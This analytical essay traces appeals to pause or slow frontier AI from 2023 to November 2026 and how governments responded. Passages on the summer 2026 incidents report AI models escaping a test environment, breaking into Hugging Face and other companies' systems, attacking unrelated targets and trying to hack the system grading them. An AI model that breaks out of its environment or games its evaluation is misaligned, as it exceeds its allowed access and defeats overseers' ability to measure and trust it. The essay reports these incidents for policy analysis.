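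Sargent and colleagues offer some evidence that wanting to lead doesn't make people hostile to international bodies. They asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above", but among people who chose one of the options, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies.

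People who cared more about American leadership were also more likely to choose a multinational partnership. Each extra point on the leadership scale raised the odds of choosing one over "none of the above" by about 18 per cent, but raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 26 per cent. Greater concern about Chinese leadership was associated with choosing the US government or private firms, and had no clear link with choosing a multinational partnership. A campaign that stressed the Chinese threat might therefore steer people towards a national programme. Respondents were choosing who should run AI, though, not who should limit it.

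### Opinion in China

Chinese people appear much more optimistic about AI than Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of respondents in China said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. The Chinese sample came from an online panel that was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and people there may be wary of criticising a technology that their government promotes. People who like AI products may still want limits on superintelligence. The survey is therefore weak evidence about whether the Chinese public would support a treaty, but it gives no sign of public pressure on Beijing to slow down.

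### From opinion to treaties

Large public majorities have often failed to produce arms control, as happened with the nuclear freeze campaign. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is an even closer comparison because the president had already signed it. About four in five Americans supported the treaty in 1999, but the Senate rejected it 51 to 48.

Such majorities can fail to influence politicians because people who tell pollsters they agree with a policy may not care much about it. Salience, the importance people give to an issue compared with others, matters more to a politician deciding what to spend time on. A senator can safely ignore the 64 per cent who say AI is moving too fast if those people choose candidates based on prices and immigration. AI became a campaign issue in the 2026 midterm elections, but data centres were a prominent part of the debate.

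Disruptive protest can draw attention to an issue. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, studied three years of British press coverage and surveyed public opinion. In April 2023, small disruptive actions by Just Stop Oil got more coverage than a peaceful climate march with at least a hundred times as many people. Much of the coverage was about the disruption, and newspapers often insulted the protesters. Even so, the group drew attention to its specific demand, an end to new oil and gas licences, and politicians had to respond. Berglund and colleagues found no sign that the group turned the public against climate policy, a finding that conflicts with the French experiment.

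The results may differ because the French participants reacted to a protest they had just read about, while the British public had years to get used to Just Stop Oil and could dislike the protesters without changing its mind about oil. For AI campaigners, peaceful tactics probably avoid much of the hostility but get less attention. A specific demand, such as opening talks with China, might at least give journalists a question to put to politicians.

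Berglund and colleagues cite research on American environmental, antinuclear and peace movements which found that protest could help change policy when public opinion was favourable and the movement had political allies, but rarely did otherwise. The freeze campaign, which helped bring about arms talks, had allies in Congress. Public opinion already favours AI campaigners on the speed of development, so winning over a few powerful legislators would probably help them more than winning over another 5 per cent of the public.

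Those legislators may not share the public's view. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noticed in 2023 that ordinary people seemed more cautious about AI than elites. In RAND's survey, people who were more familiar with AI gave more importance to American leadership, which suggests one possible reason. They weren't more worried about China, so they may have seen more to gain from the technology. If the same is true of officials, briefing them on AI could make them keener on American leadership as well as more aware of the dangers.

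Party differences make Senate approval of a treaty even harder. In Pew's survey, 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats said American leadership in AI was extremely or very important. In the ABC News poll, 24 per cent of Republicans and 40 per cent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction. A treaty would need the votes of many Republican senators, whose voters are divided over whether AI is moving too fast.

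## What followed the appeals of 2023 to August 2026

Advocates of limits on frontier AI made several prominent appeals between March 2023 and August 2026, but none led a government to limit training. The appeals did affect what some politicians discussed, though part of that change would have happened anyway.

### The letter of March 2023

The six-month pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4 and less than four months after it released ChatGPT. Its demand was narrow. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that only a few organisations could train models larger than GPT-4. The institute told people who worried about China that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Its *FLI Open Letters* puts the final count at 31,810 signatures. Pranksters added some false names early on because the letter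 leaked before the institute had a good way to check them.

The signatories included Elon Musk and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, as Fortune (2023) reported. In June, Musk told a French technology conference that he hadn't expected anyone to agree to the pause and had only wanted to put his view on record (Fortune (2023)). A month later he announced his own AI company, xAI, which later trained very large models. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that he wanted OpenAI to stop while he caught up.

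Most signatories had no such interest, but it is hard to know how many wanted exactly what the letter asked for. The institute's staff wrote it with a few experts, and everyone else saw it only when asked to sign. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of experts' motives for signing, says their names made the letter famous but questions whether they agreed with it as fully as readers assumed.

No leading company paused. Two months later the institute saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", and thought that competition had intensified (*FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps* (2023)). *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), the institute's review after a year, concluded that companies had if anything sped up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company wasn't training GPT-5, but he was describing its existing schedule, not making a concession to the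 letter.

The letter had its clearest effect in Brussels. On 17 April, a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act published a reply. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), they disagreed with some of the letter's "more alarmist statements" but accepted its core message that powerful AI needed political attention. They promised that the Act would include rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products (Members of the European Parliament, 2023). They also asked the president of the European Commission and President Biden to convene a world summit on AI.

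This meets the test of officials acting soon after an appeal and citing it. But the same politicians also wrote that the arrival of powerful AI and its rapid improvement over the past year had made them rethink their work, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers fear AI moving too fast, call for global oversight*. Dragos Tudorache, one of the Act's two lead negotiators, called the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" and treated the letter as one more signal (Fox News). EU member states had already added general-purpose AI to their draft in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT was released.

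European executives then lobbied against the Parliament's version. In an open letter in June 2023, they warned that countries with the most powerful language models would have a competitive advantage, and that heavy regulation would hurt companies developing such models (Fortune (2023)). The final Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to assess risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't stop anyone from training a larger model. The pause letter may have made these rules a little stronger or quicker, but Europe would probably have adopted similar ones without it.

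The institute also credits the letter with helping UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, press governments on its AI ethics principles. UNESCO's members had adopted the principles in 2021, so the letter gave the agency an occasion to repeat an existing request.

### Did the letter lead to Bletchley?

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, about six months after the European politicians asked for a summit. Judging by the dates, the pause letter could have led to the summit, but other events came closer to the decision to hold it.

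| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Date of the pause letter |
| 17 April | Members of the European Parliament ask for a summit |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The same three sign a statement on extinction risk |
| 7 June | The press reports that Britain will host a summit |
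| 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November | Bletchley summit |

The one-sentence May statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It didn't ask anyone to stop, so company heads could sign it. News of the summit came eight days later, according to Wikipedia's *AI Safety Summit*. When Sunak warned in October that AI might threaten humanity, he too compared the danger to nuclear war. Therefore, the extinction statement and his meeting with the company heads look like more direct influences on him than the pause letter.

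The letter may still have helped by making newspapers and officials take the subject seriously before May. Some people, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, signed both texts, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects. GPT-4 would probably have led to an international meeting about AI within a year or so anyway, so advocates more likely influenced its subject than whether it happened. Later hosts called their meetings the AI Action Summit (Paris) and the AI Impact Summit (New Delhi) and gave more attention to investment and adoption, so the first summit's focus on catastrophic risk was not inevitable.

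At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration about the risks of frontier AI. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) presents the declaration as a shared recognition of the need to work together. It succeeded in putting the subject on both governments' agendas, but it set no limit on training and had no means of enforcement. At Seoul the next year, a group of mostly allied governments, which did not include China, agreed to link their AI safety institutes.

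Biden's order required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. It would probably have come without the letter, since his administration had published principles for AI before ChatGPT existed. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### The prohibition statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories that day, and the institute soon reported over 15,000. They ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, to Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had criticised the 2023 letter, signed this one although its demand was much stricter. But the institute's list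 of leading names included no head of a major AI company.

Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) noted that Silicon Valley hadn't heeded the institute's earlier call. The new petition didn't change what the White House was doing, either. Nine days later, officials were reading hundreds of comments on which AI rules to cut (Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape* (2025)). They had asked for those comments before the petition appeared, so this wasn't a reaction to it.

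Other advocates have used the appeal more than governments have. MIRI's treaty designers treated it as a demand that needed a workable treaty text, and British campaigners cited it when they called for a moratorium. Bannon's signature might one day help persuade Republican senators, but he is not in Congress and his signature does not commit any of them.

### ControlAI at Westminster

ControlAI took a slower approach and briefed British politicians one at a time. The best account of its results is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author from a volunteer community that works with ControlAI. They declare the conflict of interest.

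ControlAI began in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed its statement, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff did this work. Nearly half of the politicians who agreed to meet them and weren't already supporters signed. The Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 MPs, or 7 per cent of the House of Commons, had signed.

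The signatories agreed to less than ControlAI wants. Its *Campaign Statement* warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. It does not call for a pause, a prohibition or a treaty with China. The 125 signatures therefore show that many politicians will acknowledge the danger in public, but not how many would vote to stop training.

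The campaign also led to action in Parliament. Peers held two debates on superintelligence, and in March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by early May. It probably wouldn't exist without the campaign, so ControlAI's influence is easier to establish than the 2023 letter's.

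The government has moved much less. Labour promised in 2024 to regulate the most powerful models but had produced no bill by December 2025, when more than 100 politicians supported the campaign (Particle News' *More than 100 UK lawmakers urge binding controls on frontier AI*). Ministers answered that existing rules were sufficient (Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*). ControlAI had given Downing Street a full draft bill, but Sobel, rather than the government, was due to introduce the group's proposed ban on superintelligence in September 2026 as a private member's bill. Such bills rarely become law without government support (MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026)).

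Companies meanwhile had far better access to ministers. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings, while everyone outside the industry had 28 combined. The figures suggest that ministers heard much more about growth than about loss of control. They don't prove that lobbying stopped a bill, because ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies that might invest. Campaigners also blamed pressure from the United States (TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls*).

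lgonza compares ControlAI with eight earlier British campaigns and finds that it recruited parliamentarians unusually fast. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask is the more useful comparison for anyone who wants a law. In that campaign, 412 MPs signed a motion for binding climate targets, a government bill followed within 18 months of the launch, and Parliament passed it in 2008. The Big Ask had roughly nine times as many MPs as ControlAI, as well as 200,000 people writing letters and an issue that voters already knew.

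Other British advocates have mostly won attention too. *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group's own review, lists an open letter signed by 63 politicians, a conference in the European Parliament and a role in the largest AI protest so far. ControlAI's smaller American operation may matter more for an agreement between the United States and China. With little more than one full-time employee, it briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of over 90 congressional offices in about nine months.

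### Lord Hunt's call

In February 2026, as governments met for the summit in New Delhi, the Labour peer Philip Hunt asked Britain to lead work on an international moratorium on superintelligence. Hunt spoke for himself in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, but he had served as a minister under three prime ministers. He complained that countries couldn't listen to such calls while competing for investment from the same AI companies.

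Hunt cited Britain's part in earlier agreements, including the treaty banning anti-personnel land mines, which neither the United States nor China has joined. Britain could draft an AI agreement and gather supporters, but the two countries whose consent matters most might stay out again. Hunt's article produced no measurable change in government policy, but it is evidence of ControlAI's reach, because a former minister was asking for a moratorium when most of the group's supporters had signed only a request for regulation.

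### Company leaders' offers

Hunt also relied on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at Davos in January that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined. Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. Musk had said in December that he would slow AI and robotics if he could. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) quotes all three to support a moratorium.

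Such offers are easy to make while nobody expects the condition to be met. None of the three men said which rivals would have to join, how long the pause would last or what inspection would satisfy him, and meanwhile their companies trained larger models. But the remarks make it harder for a politician to claim that only people outside the industry want the option to stop. A senator can now question Hassabis or Amodei under oath about the terms he would accept.

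The companies became more explicit about slowing development in June 2026. Anthropic published research on how much of its own development AI was doing, and argued that frontier AI might need a coordinated slowdown or pause (The Executive Brief's *Anthropic employee's quote shows AI work has turned into a blur*). OpenAI called for an international body with the power to slow frontier development, but in the same post kept its goal of building an automated AI researcher, according to TokenFeed's *OpenAI discovers humans are in fact worth keeping around*. Both companies cited progress in automated research as their reason, so campaigners probably influenced the wording of these statements more than their timing.

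### The data-centre bill

Only one of these appeals, the Sanders bill of 25 March 2026, was a proposed federal law to halt part of the AI industry. Sanders's announcement of the bill quoted the 2023 letter's demand that governments impose a moratorium if companies wouldn't pause. The letter had not persuaded any company to pause, but three years later Sanders used it as expert support for his bill.

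The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and WRTV expected it to fail in both chambers (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). The same week, Trump was working to speed up federal permits for AI construction (Truthout, *Sanders and AOC Introduce Bill to Pause New AI Data Centers Nationwide*, 2026). Still, the idea gained support among Democrats. Nine representatives joined Ocasio-Cortez when she introduced the House version in June. By mid-July, Guggenheim described the push for a data-centre moratorium as going mainstream in the party (*AI's Economic Reckoning*, 2026).

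Catastrophic risk became less prominent as this happened. Sanders's announcement said safeguards should prevent harm to "the future of humanity", among other harms, and warned of a race to build an AI that destroys the planet. Ocasio-Cortez's office replaced the quoted phrase with "long-term economic and social stability" and left out the race and the scientists' letter, although Ocasio-Cortez still spoke of existential harm. Leicht had feared this would happen to a mass movement against AI. But the House version kept the export ban, so the sponsors hadn't yet traded away the part aimed at other countries.

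Local opposition would probably have produced a moratorium bill even if nobody had written about superintelligence. Sanders's office counted more than 100 communities with their own moratoriums and 12 states considering one. Residents there mostly had local complaints. Advocates of an AI pause probably contributed the bill's safety conditions and some of its justification.

### The employees' letter

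*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, and its signatures grew from 1,171 to 1,324 by early August (Willison). Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. About 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff had signed, according to a count reproduced by Mowshowitz. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the request as companies. Musk's AI business was absent, although he had signed the much stricter letter of 2023.

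People could sign without agreeing that AI should slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google wrote that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response. Nate Soares of MIRI, by contrast, thought the text played down the danger. ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) put a demand in its headline that the signatories had deliberately avoided making, which shows that even an appeal written to sound moderate can reach the public as a strict one.

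The letter's influence is hard to judge because officials had plenty of other reasons to take up AI safety that August. A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes widespread alarm inside and outside the companies. Altman was also in Washington for meetings, days before a deadline under Trump's June executive order on AI (Financial Express, *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk'*).

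After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. Some outside experts thought the incident had reached the "critical" level at which OpenAI's own policy requires a pause in development, but the company didn't confirm this. OpenAI was responding to an accident at its own laboratory, and there is no sign that the employees' request caused the response.

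The letter did lead directly to policy work. Within days, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposed steps including faster development of verification technology and diplomacy to keep cooperation possible. The group also wanted to extend the American lead over China. They argued for preparing now partly because a public backlash might otherwise lead to badly designed measures, such as broad bans on data centres. Here moderates used a radical proposal to argue for their own. But these were think-tank recommendations, and they did not oblige any government to pay for verification.

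The employees had requested an international effort, but the White House's known response was to work with companies on safety measures that it kept secret. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported this on 5 August, along with lawmakers' complaints that the strategy was ad hoc.

### Where binding restrictions came from

The Trump administration had promised to leave AI alone, but it took the strictest American action of the period. In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of safety concerns, including its ability to find security flaws. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes the White House's turn towards oversight to this new class of models. Export controls later forced Anthropic to suspend two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks. Officials also made OpenAI delay the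 full release of GPT-5.6.

On 21 May Trump postponed an order asking companies to show models to the government before release, saying he didn't want to slow America down in its race with China (PYMNTS's *President Trump Delays AI Executive Order Over Competitiveness Concerns*). Technology executives made the same argument against oversight, although Tech Brew's *Trump's AI reversal* points out that China already required approval before a model's launch. If a preview of finished models could look like a concession to China, a limit on training would face much stronger resistance.

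These restrictions delayed the release of models that companies had already trained, and they bound American companies regardless of what China did. No major appeal had asked for them in that form. Officials acted because they had seen what the models could do to computer systems.

Advocacy may have helped indirectly. After Bletchley, the American and British governments set up institutes that could test frontier models, and both institutes continued through changes of government and name. They made officials better able to notice a dangerous model, but didn't commit any government to stopping one.

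The appeals have therefore been fairly successful at getting politicians to discuss catastrophic risk and at giving those who were already interested something to cite, but they have not yet produced a binding limit on training. Three years is not long for such a campaign, since SANE's first advertisement appeared six years before the partial test ban. But three years into SANE's campaign, Eisenhower's officials were already discussing a mutual halt with Moscow, whereas the American restrictions of 2026 required nothing of China. A government that restricts a model for its ability to break into computers has a reason to want Chinese models restricted too, but it may still see its own next model as the best defence.

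## How governments responded to the slowdown call of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the AI industry to slow down. Twelve days later Xi Jinping was in Washington discussing AI with Donald Trump. Most of the diplomacy was under way before Amodei published his call, so the timing alone doesn't show that the call led to the discussion, or that the angry reactions to it caused the modest results.

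### Talks that were already planned

Trump and Xi had discussed AI guardrails when they met in Beijing in May. Two of the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thought that Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws, had made the subject more urgent. One of them, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, said Chinese officials first suspected that Mythos was American hype, or a pretext for denying the model to China. She said they then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics networks exposed.

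Lee thought this gave Beijing an incentive to support a protocol on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. She also expected China to keep accelerating its work on AI agents, which it saw as a chance to leap ahead.

By August American think tanks were suggesting topics for a US-China AI dialogue. IFP, which published the recommendations that followed the employees' letter, wanted the two governments to use it to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification. Shortly before Amodei's essay, the Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, wrote that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American delegation at a session in September. It expected no treaty, but it was already urging both sides to share their fears of losing control of AI and to start discussing how to moderate the speed of development.

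### What Amodei asked for

Amodei gave two reasons for writing *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was his alarm at the break-in at Hugging Face. By his account, OpenAI's agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the system grading it. The damage was small, but he feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet.

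Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. Its models had broken into three companies' systems during security tests in July, as Anderson Morris notes in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*. In the week of Amodei's essay, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts spread widely, so the public was already paying attention when Amodei published.

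Amodei proposed three steps, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
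3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought the 2023 pause letter had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he thought even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's argument for slowing down once there is a real system to study.

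In the essay's section on China, Amodei accepted that global pacing would need China's cooperation, but he warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. He asked Washington to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling, distillation and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Anthropic had already taken these positions. In an earlier paper on American and Chinese AI in 2028, it had praised export controls and argued that democracies must stay ahead.

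Amodei wanted any American slowdown to be "limited by the lead" over China, according to passages quoted by Shultz (2026) in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. He argued that if American companies slowed down more than that, Chinese projects would overtake them, take the risks that American companies were avoiding, and perhaps gain military dominance.

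That limit is tight, because most recent estimates put the American lead at six to nine months, less than the year or two Amodei hoped to gain. To get that much time, the United States would have to either lengthen its lead or persuade China to slow down too. His plan tries to do both, but pursuing either makes the other harder.

### Who backed it

Three of Amodei's main competitors supported him within days. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was "right" (Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026)). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

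According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, OpenAI had already paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks before a limited release, and its largest planned training run was reportedly on hold until new safeguards were ready. No leading company did as much after the 2023 letter. But OpenAI paused before Amodei published his essay, so the summer's accidents explain the pause better than the essay does.

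Others thought Amodei had asked for too little, or for the wrong things. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a treaty. Shultz welcomed the evaluators and was glad that rival company heads were talking, but objected that a chief executive was inflaming relations with the country whose help he needed. Shultz notes that Amodei conceded only, in a television interview, that the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons.

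Critics in both countries also accused the companies of acting in their own interest. Shultz argues that distillation is a commercial problem for Anthropic rather than a threat to national security. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made a similar point to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, noting that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

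The charge of self-interest fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Letting outsiders watch Anthropic's training burdens the company, and a slowdown delays products it could sell. Restrictions on Chinese chips and distillation would hurt its competitors and do it very little harm. A reader in Beijing could therefore doubt Amodei's motives for the China section even if everything he wrote about the danger was sincere.

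### Beijing's answer

Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, responded on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together (ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026)). The Global Times had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that looked like a statement about safety but was full of measures to contain China.

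China's commerce ministry was harsher, though what prompted its response is less clear. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the ministry called the essay proof that the US was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The Associated Press instead connects the ministry's complaints to an advisory that American security agencies had issued a few days earlier, accusing Chinese developers of distilling American models. The ministry may have been responding to both. The US government and the head of an American company had accused Chinese officials in the same week, so the essay can't explain all of their anger.

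The Chinese critics mostly did not dispute the case for slowing down. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted by Stan, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation on pacing while openly trying to widen the American lead. The Global Times editorial warned that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development" (NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*).

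Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, published his own warning about AI the day after Amodei's. He wanted China to move faster in building a system to manage AI security risks. But The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* shows that his fears were mostly about other people's AI. He wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws on a large scale and threaten China's infrastructure, and that AI in hostile hands endangered its political and ideological security. Chen's worry justifies a hotline and some rules about cyberattacks, but it is a poor reason to slow Chinese development and could easily be a reason to speed it up.

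Lee asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to the chips. Amodei answered, in effect, that China should accept a position behind the United States. Beijing had reason to refuse even if it shared his fears, because a freeze that preserved the American lead would benefit China less than the United States.

### Trump's answer

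Trump dismissed the call the day after it appeared. He said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger, that the United States was ahead of China, and that "whoever wins AI wins". The following Monday, he called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

He was responding to Amodei, a company head who had proposed to slow down only as far as the American lead allowed, and who wanted tighter controls on China than the administration had adopted. These qualifications made no visible difference. Supporters of a mutual pause complain about the same misunderstanding, but here it affected a much milder proposal. If Amodei could not get a hearing for a conditional slowdown, campaigners probably can't solve the problem just by stressing that they want China to join.

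Trump may have understood the proposal and still preferred to race. In May he had already cited the race with China as a reason to delay oversight, so his reaction in September is weak evidence of whether the essay changed his mind in either direction.

### The Washington summit

Officials kept talking despite the insults. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. (It was the first of his presidency. Officials from the Biden administration had met Chinese counterparts about AI in Geneva in 2024.)

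At the summit, Xi said humanity must keep the development of AI "always under human control". The two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake.

None of this limits what anyone can train. A channel lets one government warn another that a model has escaped or that an attack is not deliberate, which could matter a great deal in a crisis. MIRI sees such channels as an early step towards a treaty, but the two countries could keep one open for decades without slowing their AI development.

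Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, longer than most published estimates, and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." An agreement that inspectors could verify would require that kind of opening up, so he was objecting to verification as well as to a slower pace.

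In ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that the United States and China both wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for competition, which made aggressive joint action very difficult.

### A voluntary accord at home

The call fared better in American domestic policy. On 29 September Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes a one-page text with four layers of control. Companies would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight.

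Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. It resembles the first of Amodei's three steps, and Amodei later cited it as support for outside evaluators. It appeared 17 days after his essay, and its signatories included the companies whose heads had just endorsed outside evaluators. This is the best evidence that the call influenced a government. But the White House had been working with companies on safety measures since the summer, and the accord left out the slower pace that Amodei most wanted.

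Outside evaluation has also been weaker in practice than in the essay. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants stricter limits, writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. If American companies hesitate to show everything to evaluators they chose themselves, they will be much more reluctant to show it to inspectors from China.

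### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC afterwards that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*).

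Other accounts also suggest there was an agreement, though they describe it differently. In its summary, the Chinese government promised greater cooperation on AI, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Bessent described the most specific result the next day, when he said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

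VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. Neither government has explained which operations count as major, how much human involvement is enough, or how anyone would check (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Bessent stressed that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". It also had little to do with Amodei's call, which was about the speed of development. President Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024, without any prominent company head asking for a slowdown.

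Trump's tone had softened since September, when he rejected all guardrails. But in Shenzhen he also told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He seems to have wanted a few rules that would place no burden on American companies.

Meanwhile the United States was making it harder for China to get computing power. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on the day the two presidents met (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC but Face New AI Chip*). China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened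 countermeasures.

Amodei had asked for a crackdown on this kind of remote access, but many others wanted one too. The rule also followed a quarrel between the Treasury and the Commerce Department over how strict to be, and a spying scandal that forced out Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Bessent told CNBC that his department, the Treasury, had led the drafting with the National Security Council, according to Infobae's *Donald Trump y Xi Jinping acordaron mantener el control humano* (2026). He had also negotiated the AI channel with China. The administration evidently saw no contradiction between warning China about accidents and denying it chips.

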